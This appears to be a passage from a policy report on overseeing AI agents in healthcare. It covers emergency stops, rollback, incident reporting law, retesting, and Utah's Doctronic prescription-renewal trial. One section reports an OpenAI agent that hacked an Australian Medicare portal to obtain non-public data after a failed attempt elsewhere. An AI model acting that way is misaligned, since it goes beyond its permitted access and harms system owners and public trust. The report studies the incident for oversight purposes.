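A fallback plan needs enough staff, a procedure they can follow without the agents, and a list of unfinished tasks.

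The plan should name the people who take over on each shift, including nights and weekends, and list the other work they will drop. They need access to the patient's record and a short form that covers the checks the agents make, on paper if the computers are also down. In the medication service, these checks are the current dose, allergies, new symptoms and the date of the last kidney and potassium test. Patients also need to know that the service is off, so the intake agent's page should switch to a fixed message with a telephone number and advice for emergencies.

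The hospital should take the list of unfinished tasks from its own log, because it can't rely on the stopped agents to produce one. For each patient, the list should show the last completed step, the days of medicine left, any reported symptoms and who is now responsible for the case. Saving a copy outside the service every 15 minutes would protect the list if the whole system failed.

Restarting agents can cause new errors. If the coordinating agent stopped while sending a prescription, its records may not show whether the pharmacy received it, and sending it again could give the patient a double supply. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the action did not happen the first time, if repeating it has no further effect, or if the receiving system removes duplicates. A unique number on each prescription would let the pharmacy's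 system reject a second copy. Before the agents restart, staff also have to close the cases they handled by hand.

### How to rehearse a stop

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends at least one tabletop exercise in which staff activate the stop and work through the fallback procedure. It says such exercises find problems such as a pause that does not reach every part of the system, or a procedure that relies on a role nobody covers at night.

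A discussion around a table can't show how long the stop takes, so the hospital should also hold live drills:

1. Staff load several fictitious patients into the service, leaving each case at a different step.
2. A nurse who doesn't know the time of the drill in advance receives a warning and has to decide whether to stop the agents.
3. An observer times the stop, from the nurse's order to the last outgoing message, and tries to send a test prescription afterwards. A technical block keeps it from reaching a real pharmacy.
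4. The fallback team works from the list of unfinished tasks for an hour, while extra staff stand by for real patients.
5. The observer counts the fictitious cases missing from the list and measures how long the most urgent one waited.
6. Staff restart the service and check for duplicate prescriptions.

The chapter lets each hospital decide how often to test. A reasonable minimum would be a drill before launch, after every major update and twice a year, including once at night.

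### What staff can reverse

Restoring an agent to an earlier state is much easier than undoing its effects on a patient. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on interrupting agents, distinguishes an agent's working memory, which engineers can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which they can only partly roll back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, and even fewer could undo effects outside the system.

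*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into reversible ones, ones that a second action can compensate for, and irreversible ones. A draft prescription is reversible, staff can at best compensate for a sent order or a dispensed drug, and a dose taken is irreversible:

| Stage | What staff can do | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Delete it | Nothing, unless someone has already relied on it |
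| Order sent to the pharmacy | Send a cancellation and get confirmation | The pharmacist may fill the order before reading the cancellation |
| Drug dispensed | Telephone the patient and arrange a replacement | The patient may not answer, or may already have taken some |
| Dose taken | Test the patient and treat any effects | The dose itself, and any injury |

The paper also warns against misleading users into thinking they can undo everything. An "undo" button beside a sent prescription would be misleading because it can only send a cancellation request. The screen should show "cancellation requested" until the pharmacy confirms it. Every cancelled renewal also needs a new decision, since the patient may still need the medicine.

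*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes declaring a reversibility class for each action available to an agent, and contrasts this with software that searches for a way to undo each action as the agent works. Declaring the class in advance suits hospitals better, because clinicians can examine it before anyone depends on it. For a prescription, though, the class has to change with time, because cancelling the prescription is useless once the patient has swallowed the tablets.

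Suppose 150 of the 250 prescriptions are still at pharmacies when staff stop the faulty service, and patients have collected the other 100. Staff can cancel the 150 in bulk if the log holds the pharmacy's reference number for each. Phoning the 100 patients takes more than eight hours at five minutes a call, so staff should begin with those whose current records show the most dangerous conflict, such as a recent high potassium result.

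A holding period gives the hospital more time to reverse mistakes. Suppose the service approves 40 prescriptions an hour and each waits four hours before it leaves the hospital. If staff stop the service after 6.25 hours, only 90 prescriptions have gone out (40 × 2.25), and staff can delete the other 160 as easily as drafts. Most patients with a week's tablets left would not mind the wait, but urgent renewals would have to skip it.

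### Do stop buttons and rollback work for agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that emergency stops and rollback work reliably. Emergency stops triggered by set events require someone to foresee those events, which is often impossible when an agent works in new situations. Rollback requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. They call the EU's AI Act naive for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

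The point about unforeseen events applies mainly to automatic pauses. A nurse can press a stop button for a reason nobody predicted, and a volume cap works without anyone knowing why the agent has sped up. But both work only if the fault lasts long enough for someone to respond. If a loop sent 250 renewals in one minute, a stop that took 35 seconds to take effect would let about 146 through, even if the halt order came at the start. Gardhouse and colleagues are also right about irreversible actions, since no control can undo a dose already given.

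The hospital should require prior approval for actions that happen too fast to stop or can't be reversed. Dinc and Ardic, for example, would require a monitoring agent for patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, to get a person's consent before any change of dose. Approval also limits how fast agents can act. If a careful check takes three minutes, one reviewer can release at most 20 renewals an hour, as long as the software doesn't allow bulk approval.

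Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the purpose of using agents. That expense is a good reason not to require prior approval for routine reminders, but it may be a reason not to use an agent for an action that could kill someone before anyone noticed.

In an emergency, such as when a patient is about to fall, there is no time for a person to approve what an agent does, so the hospital has to set limits in advance. For example, it could let a robot speak to the patient and call a nurse but not touch anyone.

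## Reporting errors and correcting the system

When a reviewer refuses a dangerous renewal, that patient is safe, but the agents may repeat the mistake until someone finds the cause and fixes it. The law requires developers, and sometimes hospitals, to report the most serious problems within days. Most errors are less serious, so a hospital also needs its own way to find and fix their causes.

### From a noticed problem to a tested fix

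Suppose a pharmacist phones the medication service because a renewal conflicts with a medicine that another clinic started last week. The table lists suggested responsibilities and deadlines for responding.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Any clinician, patient, pharmacist or automatic monitor | At once, through one telephone number or button |
| Record | Whoever takes the report, while the software attaches the log of the case | The same shift |
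| Classify | A safety officer with clinical training | One hour if patients may still be at risk, otherwise one working day |
| Investigate | The hospital's safety team and the developer | First findings within five working days |
| Correct | Whoever controls the faulty part | Set by the safety officer, with the affected action paused if it is dangerous |
| Retest | A clinician who did not design the fix | Before the action resumes |
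| Report | The hospital to the developer, the developer to the regulator | One working day for the hospital, the legal deadline for the developer |

Organisations can't leave reporting until the other steps in the table are finished, even though it is listed last, because legal deadlines run from the day an organisation learns of the incident. The developer's deadline usually starts only when the developer learns of it. If a hospital keeps a problem to itself for two months, the developer can still report it on time, so the contract should require the hospital to tell the developer about problems quickly.

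The safety officer should classify a problem by the harm it could plausibly have caused. The pharmacist's call prevented any injury, but the same clash could kill the next patient. The officer must also identify what failed. If the records agent has no access to other clinics' prescriptions, rewriting the medication agent's instructions will not help.

The hospital should also tell the pharmacist what it changed. People who never hear back are likely to stop calling.

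### Reporting deadlines in Europe and the United States

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compares what the two EU laws require after a product is on sale. The table gives the deadlines from both laws and from the American rules on device reports.

| Rules | Who reports | Event | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) | Manufacturer | Serious threat to public health | 2 days |
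| | | Death or unanticipated serious decline in health | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | Developer | Widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | | Death | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| US device reports | Manufacturer | Event requiring action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
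| | | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days |
| | Hospital | Death (to FDA and the manufacturer) or serious injury (to the manufacturer) | 10 working days |

Under both EU laws, a company must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or has good reason to suspect one, and it can send an incomplete report first.

The rules differ on near misses. The MDR covers incidents that "might have led" to death or serious harm, so a dangerous prescription renewal that a pharmacist caught could count. The AI Act covers only incidents that lead to harm. American manufacturers must report some malfunctions that injured nobody, but hospitals don't have to. The reporting duty for hospitals excludes physicians' offices, so a doctor who runs a prescribing agent in a small practice may have no federal duty to report even a death.

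Post-market surveillance under the MDR goes beyond incident reporting. Manufacturers must keep collecting data on how a device performs and use it to update their risk assessment. They must also summarise the findings in a periodic safety report, at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes. If minor incidents or expected side effects become significantly more frequent, the manufacturer must send the authorities a trend report. The AI Act also requires monitoring, but Shojaei and colleagues found no equivalent duty to report trends.

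### How the EU rules combine: a prostate MRI system

Shojaei and colleagues apply both laws to a system that sorts prostate scans. It checks MRI images and clinical data for cancer that needs treatment. If it rules out such cancer with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. It forwards every other scan to a radiologist. Their study is a legal analysis, and they collected no patient data.

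Suppose a hospital finds cancer in several men whose scans the system had ruled out. The radiology team should keep the scans, the system's outputs and the heatmaps that mark suspicious areas. It should report the cluster to the manufacturer and the authority as a suspected serious incident. The manufacturer has to submit the formal report and investigate. Shojaei and colleagues advise hospitals to avoid local fixes during the investigation, because changing the system could destroy evidence of the cause. The hospital can still send every scan to a radiologist in the meantime, which protects patients without changing the software.

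If the investigation shows that the system misses cancers under one scanner setting, the manufacturer must correct the fault and send users a field safety notice. The notice describes the risk, the affected versions and what users have to do. The hospital might have to stop automatic rule-outs for that setting until the update arrives.

The manufacturer of the hospital's system would normally have to report these missed cancers only once. For medical devices, Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights, which leaves deaths and injuries to be reported under the MDR. If the system missed more cancers in one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to report under the AI Act as well, though it is unclear how large a gap would amount to a breach. The same national authority handles both laws for medical devices, so both reports should go to the same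 office.

The MDR and the AI Act differ more on problems that have not yet hurt anyone. If a system gives low-confidence outputs for a rising number of obvious cancers, the MDR could require a trend report even if radiologists catch them all, but the AI Act would not.

The system would have no benefit if radiologists still read every scan, so Shojaei and colleagues suggest that they read a random sample of the scans it rules out. A small sample is likely to miss rare errors. If the system ruled out 400 scans in a month and four of them showed cancer, a radiologist who read 20 at random would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the four. For a 95% chance, the radiologist would have to read more than half of the 400. The hospital should therefore combine samples from many months and check whether patients whose scans the system ruled out are later diagnosed with cancer.

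### Harm that fits no report form

Suppose the man who takes lisinopril develops a dangerous potassium level after the medication service has moved his blood test three times. His doctor could report the high potassium as a known side effect of the drug, but that report might never mention an agent. A device report must identify the device that malfunctioned, but the scheduling agent probably isn't a device, and it moved each appointment correctly. There is no privacy breach to report because nobody disclosed his data. The hospital's own form may require the name of the staff member who made the error, but no staff member made one.

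Agents make this problem more common because they act across several products. If five vendors supplied the five agents, each vendor could find that its agent had worked as designed and conclude that it had nothing to report. Harm from inaction is also hard to report because no single event marks its start.

Other harms may not count as medical injuries. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, gathered the views of 20 people in the UK, most of them from minority or marginalised groups. The study considers harms that device, privacy and negligence law might not cover, such as being disbelieved or treated without empathy. One example is a triage robot that fails to recognise that a patient is hard of hearing or speaks with an accent. The sample is too small to show how common such harms are. A hospital could easily record them as complaints about service and never connect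 them to the software.

The hospital should add a question to every existing report form asking whether an AI agent took part in the patient's care, and have the records system fill in the answer and the case number automatically. A separate form for AI would probably make reporting harder, because staff would first have to know that an agent was involved. The hospital should also accept reports that don't name a product or culprit, and assign one team to investigate the whole case.

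### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails released to parliament. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

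| Period in 2026 | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew of the breach but had not told the Australian government | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 19 September | OpenAI's email reached the agency, but it took nine days for the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator to learn of the breach | 9 days |

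A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period. If OpenAI had been required to notify the government within 15 days of documenting the breach, it would have had to do so by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it sent the email. But a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't shorten the weeks before that. A notification rule therefore needs a separate duty to monitor agents, because otherwise companies that monitor less carefully would have more time before they must report.

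The third delay came partly from how OpenAI reported the breach. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timeliness and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents of this kind. A reporting rule should therefore name an address that someone monitors at all hours and require the recipient to confirm receipt.

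The review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour by agents. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The law should set a deadline in hours or days, since OpenAI and the government could easily disagree about what "rapidly" means.

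Public bodies can also be slow to report problems. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports on an audit of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Over seven years, the agency reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them at least 50 days after it learned of the breach.

The medical reporting rules described above would probably not have covered the OpenAI breach, because the agent was not a medical device and no patient was hurt. Privacy laws often apply only when personal information is involved. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor, but the same behaviour in a prescribing system could be very dangerous. Rules for healthcare should require a report whenever an agent gets into a health system without permission, even if it does no visible damage.

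### When a change requires retesting

Fixing a fault means changing the system, and the change can introduce new faults. A hospital can match the amount of retesting to what has changed:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New underlying model | All the original tests, followed by a period in which the new version runs beside the old one without acting |
| New instructions, or "prompt" | The cases that the instructions concern, plus a fixed set of dangerous cases |
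| New tool or data source | Failed searches, missing data and outdated data, tested across the whole service |
| New permission | The same classification and testing as for a new action |
| New review screen or heavier workload | A new round of planted errors to measure what reviewers catch |

A change that only restricts the agents, such as removing a permission, can take effect immediately if patients are at risk. Staff should still test it soon afterwards, because another agent may depend on the access they removed.

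Hospitals can test an update with less clinician time by rerunning past cases. Suppose the old and new versions of the medication agent each process the same 1,000 past requests and disagree on 30. Clinicians can judge just those 30, without knowing which version made which proposal. If they prefer the old version in 20 cases and the new one in 10, the update may have made the agent worse. But two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so the hospital should test more cases before deciding. This method can't find errors that both versions make, and it can't show how patients would respond if the intake agent asked different questions.

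Fan and colleagues found that most studies of medical agents focus on accuracy and assess tool selection, error recovery and the reliability of execution less consistently. Published research is therefore little help in setting a baseline for these last three, and a hospital should measure them itself before the first update.

Hospitals have to know when an AI system has been updated. Shojaei and colleagues advise them to check which version is running after each update and to record who approved the update, what was checked and whether any temporary safeguards were added.

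### Change plans agreed with the FDA

In the United States, a developer generally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan with its application, and if FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

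In its guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan for changing an AI device have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the tests, the passing scores and how the developer will release each update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

For the medication service, a plan could allow the developer to replace the medication agent's model only if the new one passed every test involving a dangerous interaction and made no more errors than the old one in any large group of patients. It could also let the developer add two named blood pressure medicines after further tests. Renewing opioids would need a new application, because the plan doesn't cover it and it would change what the device is for.

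These plans suit changes that a developer can describe precisely. An agent's developer may not know what next year's model will be able to do, or when the supplier will withdraw the current one. A plan that allowed "model improvements" in general would give FDA little to review. The plan can still set the tests in advance, so the developer can't choose easier ones after seeing the results.

The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change that the developer specified in the original conformity assessment does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

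Hospitals can use the same idea for software that no regulator reviews. A contract could list the updates that the vendor may install once they pass agreed tests, and require the hospital's consent for any other update.

### Learning from biased corrections

Developers can use reviewers' corrections to improve an agent, but some of those corrections will be wrong. At the break-even point for human review calculated earlier, reviewers fix 14 wrong proposals in every 1,000, make about 14 correct ones wrong, and approve six wrong ones. An agent that learned from these decisions would get about as many bad corrections as good ones, plus the six mistaken approvals.

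Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. Reviewers might shorten renewals more often for patients who need an interpreter, because it is harder to ask them about symptoms. The agent would then learn to propose 30 days for these patients itself. The override rate would fall because reviewers had less to correct, and the agent would appear to have improved, even though these patients had to request their tablets three times as often.

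The prostate system has a different gap, because radiologists correct only the scans it forwards to them. If its developer treated every ruled-out scan as free of cancer during retraining, the system would learn to repeat its misses.

The AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. That provision may not cover a developer who retrains a system separately and releases it as a new version, although the Act's general rules on training data would still apply.

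A hospital should not let agents learn directly from reviewers' approvals and changes. Clinicians could first judge a sample of these without knowing whether each decision came from the agent or the reviewer. The developer can then train the agent on the decisions they confirm and compare its results for different groups of patients, using test cases left out of the training. This takes clinicians' time, but without it the hospital can't tell whether the agent is learning to make sound medical decisions or just to copy its reviewers' habits.

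### Should hospitals share near misses?

A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the wrong prescription renewals an agent proposes, pharmacists catch half of the rest, and one in 20 of those that reach patients causes an injury. There would be about 133 wrong proposals for each injury. A system that collected only injury reports would miss more than 99% of the errors, and a small hospital might wait years for a case that revealed the fault.

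In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI safety events voluntarily, with identifying details removed. Aviation provides a long-standing model, in which pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

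Hospitals have reasons to hesitate before reporting errors. A patient's lawyer could use a report as evidence that the hospital knew of a fault and kept using the agent. Removing names may not protect patients, because a rare disease and a date can identify someone in a small town. Vendors may also object to publishing their instructions or internal messages. A vendor with many customers who report carefully could look worse than one whose customers report nothing.

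American law partly addresses the concern about liability. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to send safety reports to patient safety organisations, and federal law generally keeps those reports out of court. The protection doesn't cover the original medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. But the protection was designed for healthcare providers, and a software developer that submits its own account of a fault might not be covered.

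Confidentiality would be harder to justify if it also hid injuries. Hospitals and developers should report injuries to regulators under the usual deadlines and tell the patients. For near misses, other hospitals need only a few details: the product and version, the type of action, what went wrong, how someone caught it and what fixed it. An independent body could collect these details and warn every user of the product without naming the hospital. It should not use the reports to rank vendors, because a high count may only mean that more people are looking for errors.

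## Widening autonomy in stages: the Utah prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah began a trial of an AI agent, built by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. In the first stage, which was still under way in August 2026, a doctor approves every renewal. If the agent proves safe, doctors will review its decisions after it makes them, and eventually only a sample of them. The contract, the state's letters and some early results are public, so outsiders can check whether each stage produces enough evidence to justify the next.

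### The sandbox and the rules Utah waived

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial in which a government relaxes certain rules under agreed conditions. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules only with the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

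A sandbox lets a state learn from real patients before it writes a permanent law. But Utah's office needs independent reviewers, because it has to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and it gets most of its data from the company it is testing.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although its title still calls it a draft. It lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time. The state agreed not to enforce:

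- the ban on unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's agent renews a covered prescription
- parts of the telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient
- rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient.

Under the last waiver, a renewal can be issued in the name of a doctor who has never seen the case, and the state will not discipline that doctor for it. Patients can still sue. Federal law also still applies, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

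### How a renewal works

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard. This also stops people from opening several accounts to collect extra supplies.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the medicine and dose and matches the name to the verified identity.
3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician.
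4. The agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The agent approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, or escalates the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.
6. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The agent cannot start a medicine or change a treatment plan. The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, including lisinopril, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion does not rule out every drug for which laboratory tests matter, since the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin,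 a diabetes drug on the list, and to some blood pressure medicines.

The agent may not have access to those test results, because a Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received but does not reliably include laboratory results. If the 67-year-old man in the hypothetical medication service used Doctronic, the agent might have to rely on his own account of when he last had a potassium test.

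### Insurance and reporting

The agreement requires Doctronic to protect the state from claims but does not require it to carry insurance. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI (Fortune, 2026). Yet its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). A sandbox agreement should require insurance, because a company can cancel a policy it bought voluntarily, and should forbid disclaimers like Doctronic's.

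Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the agent accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so and does not require the company to look for harm. A patient who collapses and goes to hospital may never think to tell Doctronic. Calling a sample of patients a month after renewal would find some of these cases.

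### The three phases

| Phase | Patients or cases | Physician review | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Prior approval |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | Later review |
| 3 | All later renewals | 5–10% each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Later review of a sample |

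The signed agreement applies the figure of 250 to all patients together, whatever medicine they take. Some accounts apply it to each class of medicine instead. The drug list has nine classes, so that reading would have required 2,250 reviews before phase two.

Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for those 1,000 patients. The director of the AI office can amend this protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division.

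The agreement names benchmarks, such as the agent's approval rate and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. The approval rate is a poor measure of safety because an agent can raise it by being less careful. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the agent must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins. This requirement is better than moving on automatically after the 250th patient, but it lets officials decide what counts as consistent after they have seen the results.

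### What the results of May 2026 show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians judged the cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report percentages but not the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The last column of the table shows what the percentages would mean if there had been 250 cases.

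| Result | Published share | Out of 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 180 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | 164 |
| First physician wanted more information | 9% of recommended renewals | 16 |
| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | 3% of recommended renewals | 5 |
| Agent escalated the case | 28% of all cases | 70 |
| Physician agreed with escalating | 69% of escalated cases | 48 |
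| Physician found the agent too cautious | 31% of escalated cases | 22 |

When the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. The state's 97% figure is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two physicians found appropriate. This method can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody gave a second opinion on the 164 renewals that the first physician had approved. If second physicians had also questioned 9% of those, another 15 cases would have been in dispute.

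The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This suggests the agent's decisions resemble ordinary practice. But the physicians worked for the company being tested and may have missed the same problems as the agent, especially if they saw the same incomplete information. They may also have been prone to automation bias.

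Doctronic has claimed that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure measures agreement on treatment plans in the company's study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The 91% figure from Utah is more relevant because it concerns prescription renewals.

The disagreements seem to have been mild. About three months into the trial, Doctronic had rated the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

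### What has changed since May

The state has started an independent review of the reported data. The May figures predate any findings from that review, so they still depend on the company's own physicians.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. Patients could benefit from fewer needless escalations, but the company would need to retest the agent, and the May results would not apply to the new version.

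The state has also tightened some rules. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and according to the slides, one drug has left the list. The office also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and sending any worrying answer to a physician. Patients on these drugs would need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that.

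*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one of the three pilots added to the sandbox in October lets an AI system from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots have outside evaluators. Outside evaluation corrects one weakness of the Doctronic agreement.

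### How much 250 or 1,250 cases can prove

Suppose physicians check *n* renewals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

*p = 3 / n*

After 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could therefore still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%. If the service then handled 10,000 renewals a month, it would make 120 serious errors a month at the higher rate and 24 at the lower.

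Even these limits are optimistic, because they hold only if the physicians notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, the limit after 250 renewals would double to 2.4%. The formula also treats each renewal as independent, but if a patient renews three medicines, the same gap in the record may affect all three renewals.

A low overall error rate can hide a dangerously high rate for a particular drug. With 192 entries on the list and 250 patients, many drugs will have two patients or fewer. Even if the agent handled all five of five apixaban renewals correctly, its error rate for apixaban could still be as high as 45%. Phase one can therefore show that the agent handles common requests reasonably well, but it can provide very little evidence about rarely prescribed drugs.

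### How long a sample takes to find an error

If 0.5% of renewals are wrong and physicians read ten a month, they will read an average of 200 renewals over 20 months to find the first error. The chance of finding at least one error within a 12-month agreement is 45%.

Utah's sample is a percentage, so it grows with the service. This shortens the time to the first discovery but does not reduce the number of patients affected before it. If physicians read a share *s* of all renewals and recognise every error they read, then on average

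*errors made by the time of the first discovery = 1 / s*

If physicians check a 10% sample of renewals, the first error they find is on average the tenth the agent has made. With a 5% sample it is on average the twentieth, so 19 other patients have already received a wrong renewal that nobody noticed. These averages are the same whether errors are common or rare.

A state could improve on this without adding work by sampling renewals according to risk. Doctronic's list includes both vitamin D and blood thinners, but the agreement does not require physicians to read a larger share of the blood thinner renewals. Physicians could instead read every blood thinner renewal and 1% of vitamin renewals.

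### The case for the trial

The main argument for the trial is that many patients miss doses. The state's memorandum cites estimates that link missed doses to about 125,000 American deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. Faster renewals can prevent only a fraction of these deaths. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of missed doses to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes people who cannot afford the medicine.

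Access to care is a more direct benefit. The memorandum cites a 2023 estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an agent can answer within minutes, at night and in several languages.

The state also argues that critics compare the agent with an unrealistically careful doctor. In busy clinics, a doctor who does not know the patient may approve a queue of renewal requests with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of some medicines, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The state's argument is fair, but the memorandum acknowledges that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and that changes in a patient's record matter most in long-term illness.

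Three months into the trial, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. It would also need a comparison group to show that the agent caused any improvement. People who choose an AI service may be more organised about their medicines than those who don't, so Doctronic's users might have had good adherence without the agent.

### Physicians' objections and the replies

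Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling for the trial's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state refused to suspend the trial because a physician was still approving every renewal.

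That reply is convincing for phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases. The board was also right about consultation. Clinicians had reviewed the drug list for the state before launch, but flecainide stayed on it until members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. The state has since set up a working group with the medical board.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, likewise argues that renewing prescriptions is not a low-risk administrative task. The May results give this some support, because physicians wanted more information in 9% of the cases where the agent would have renewed the prescription.

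The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety, and it wants independent evidence before the agent acts without a physician's approval. It wants evaluators to check whether the agent misses important problems or treats some groups of patients worse. Utah can collect most of this evidence during phase one, while physicians still approve each renewal, even if supporters are right that getting it requires a trial. A longer first phase would take more of physicians' time, but it would not expose patients to unreviewed decisions.

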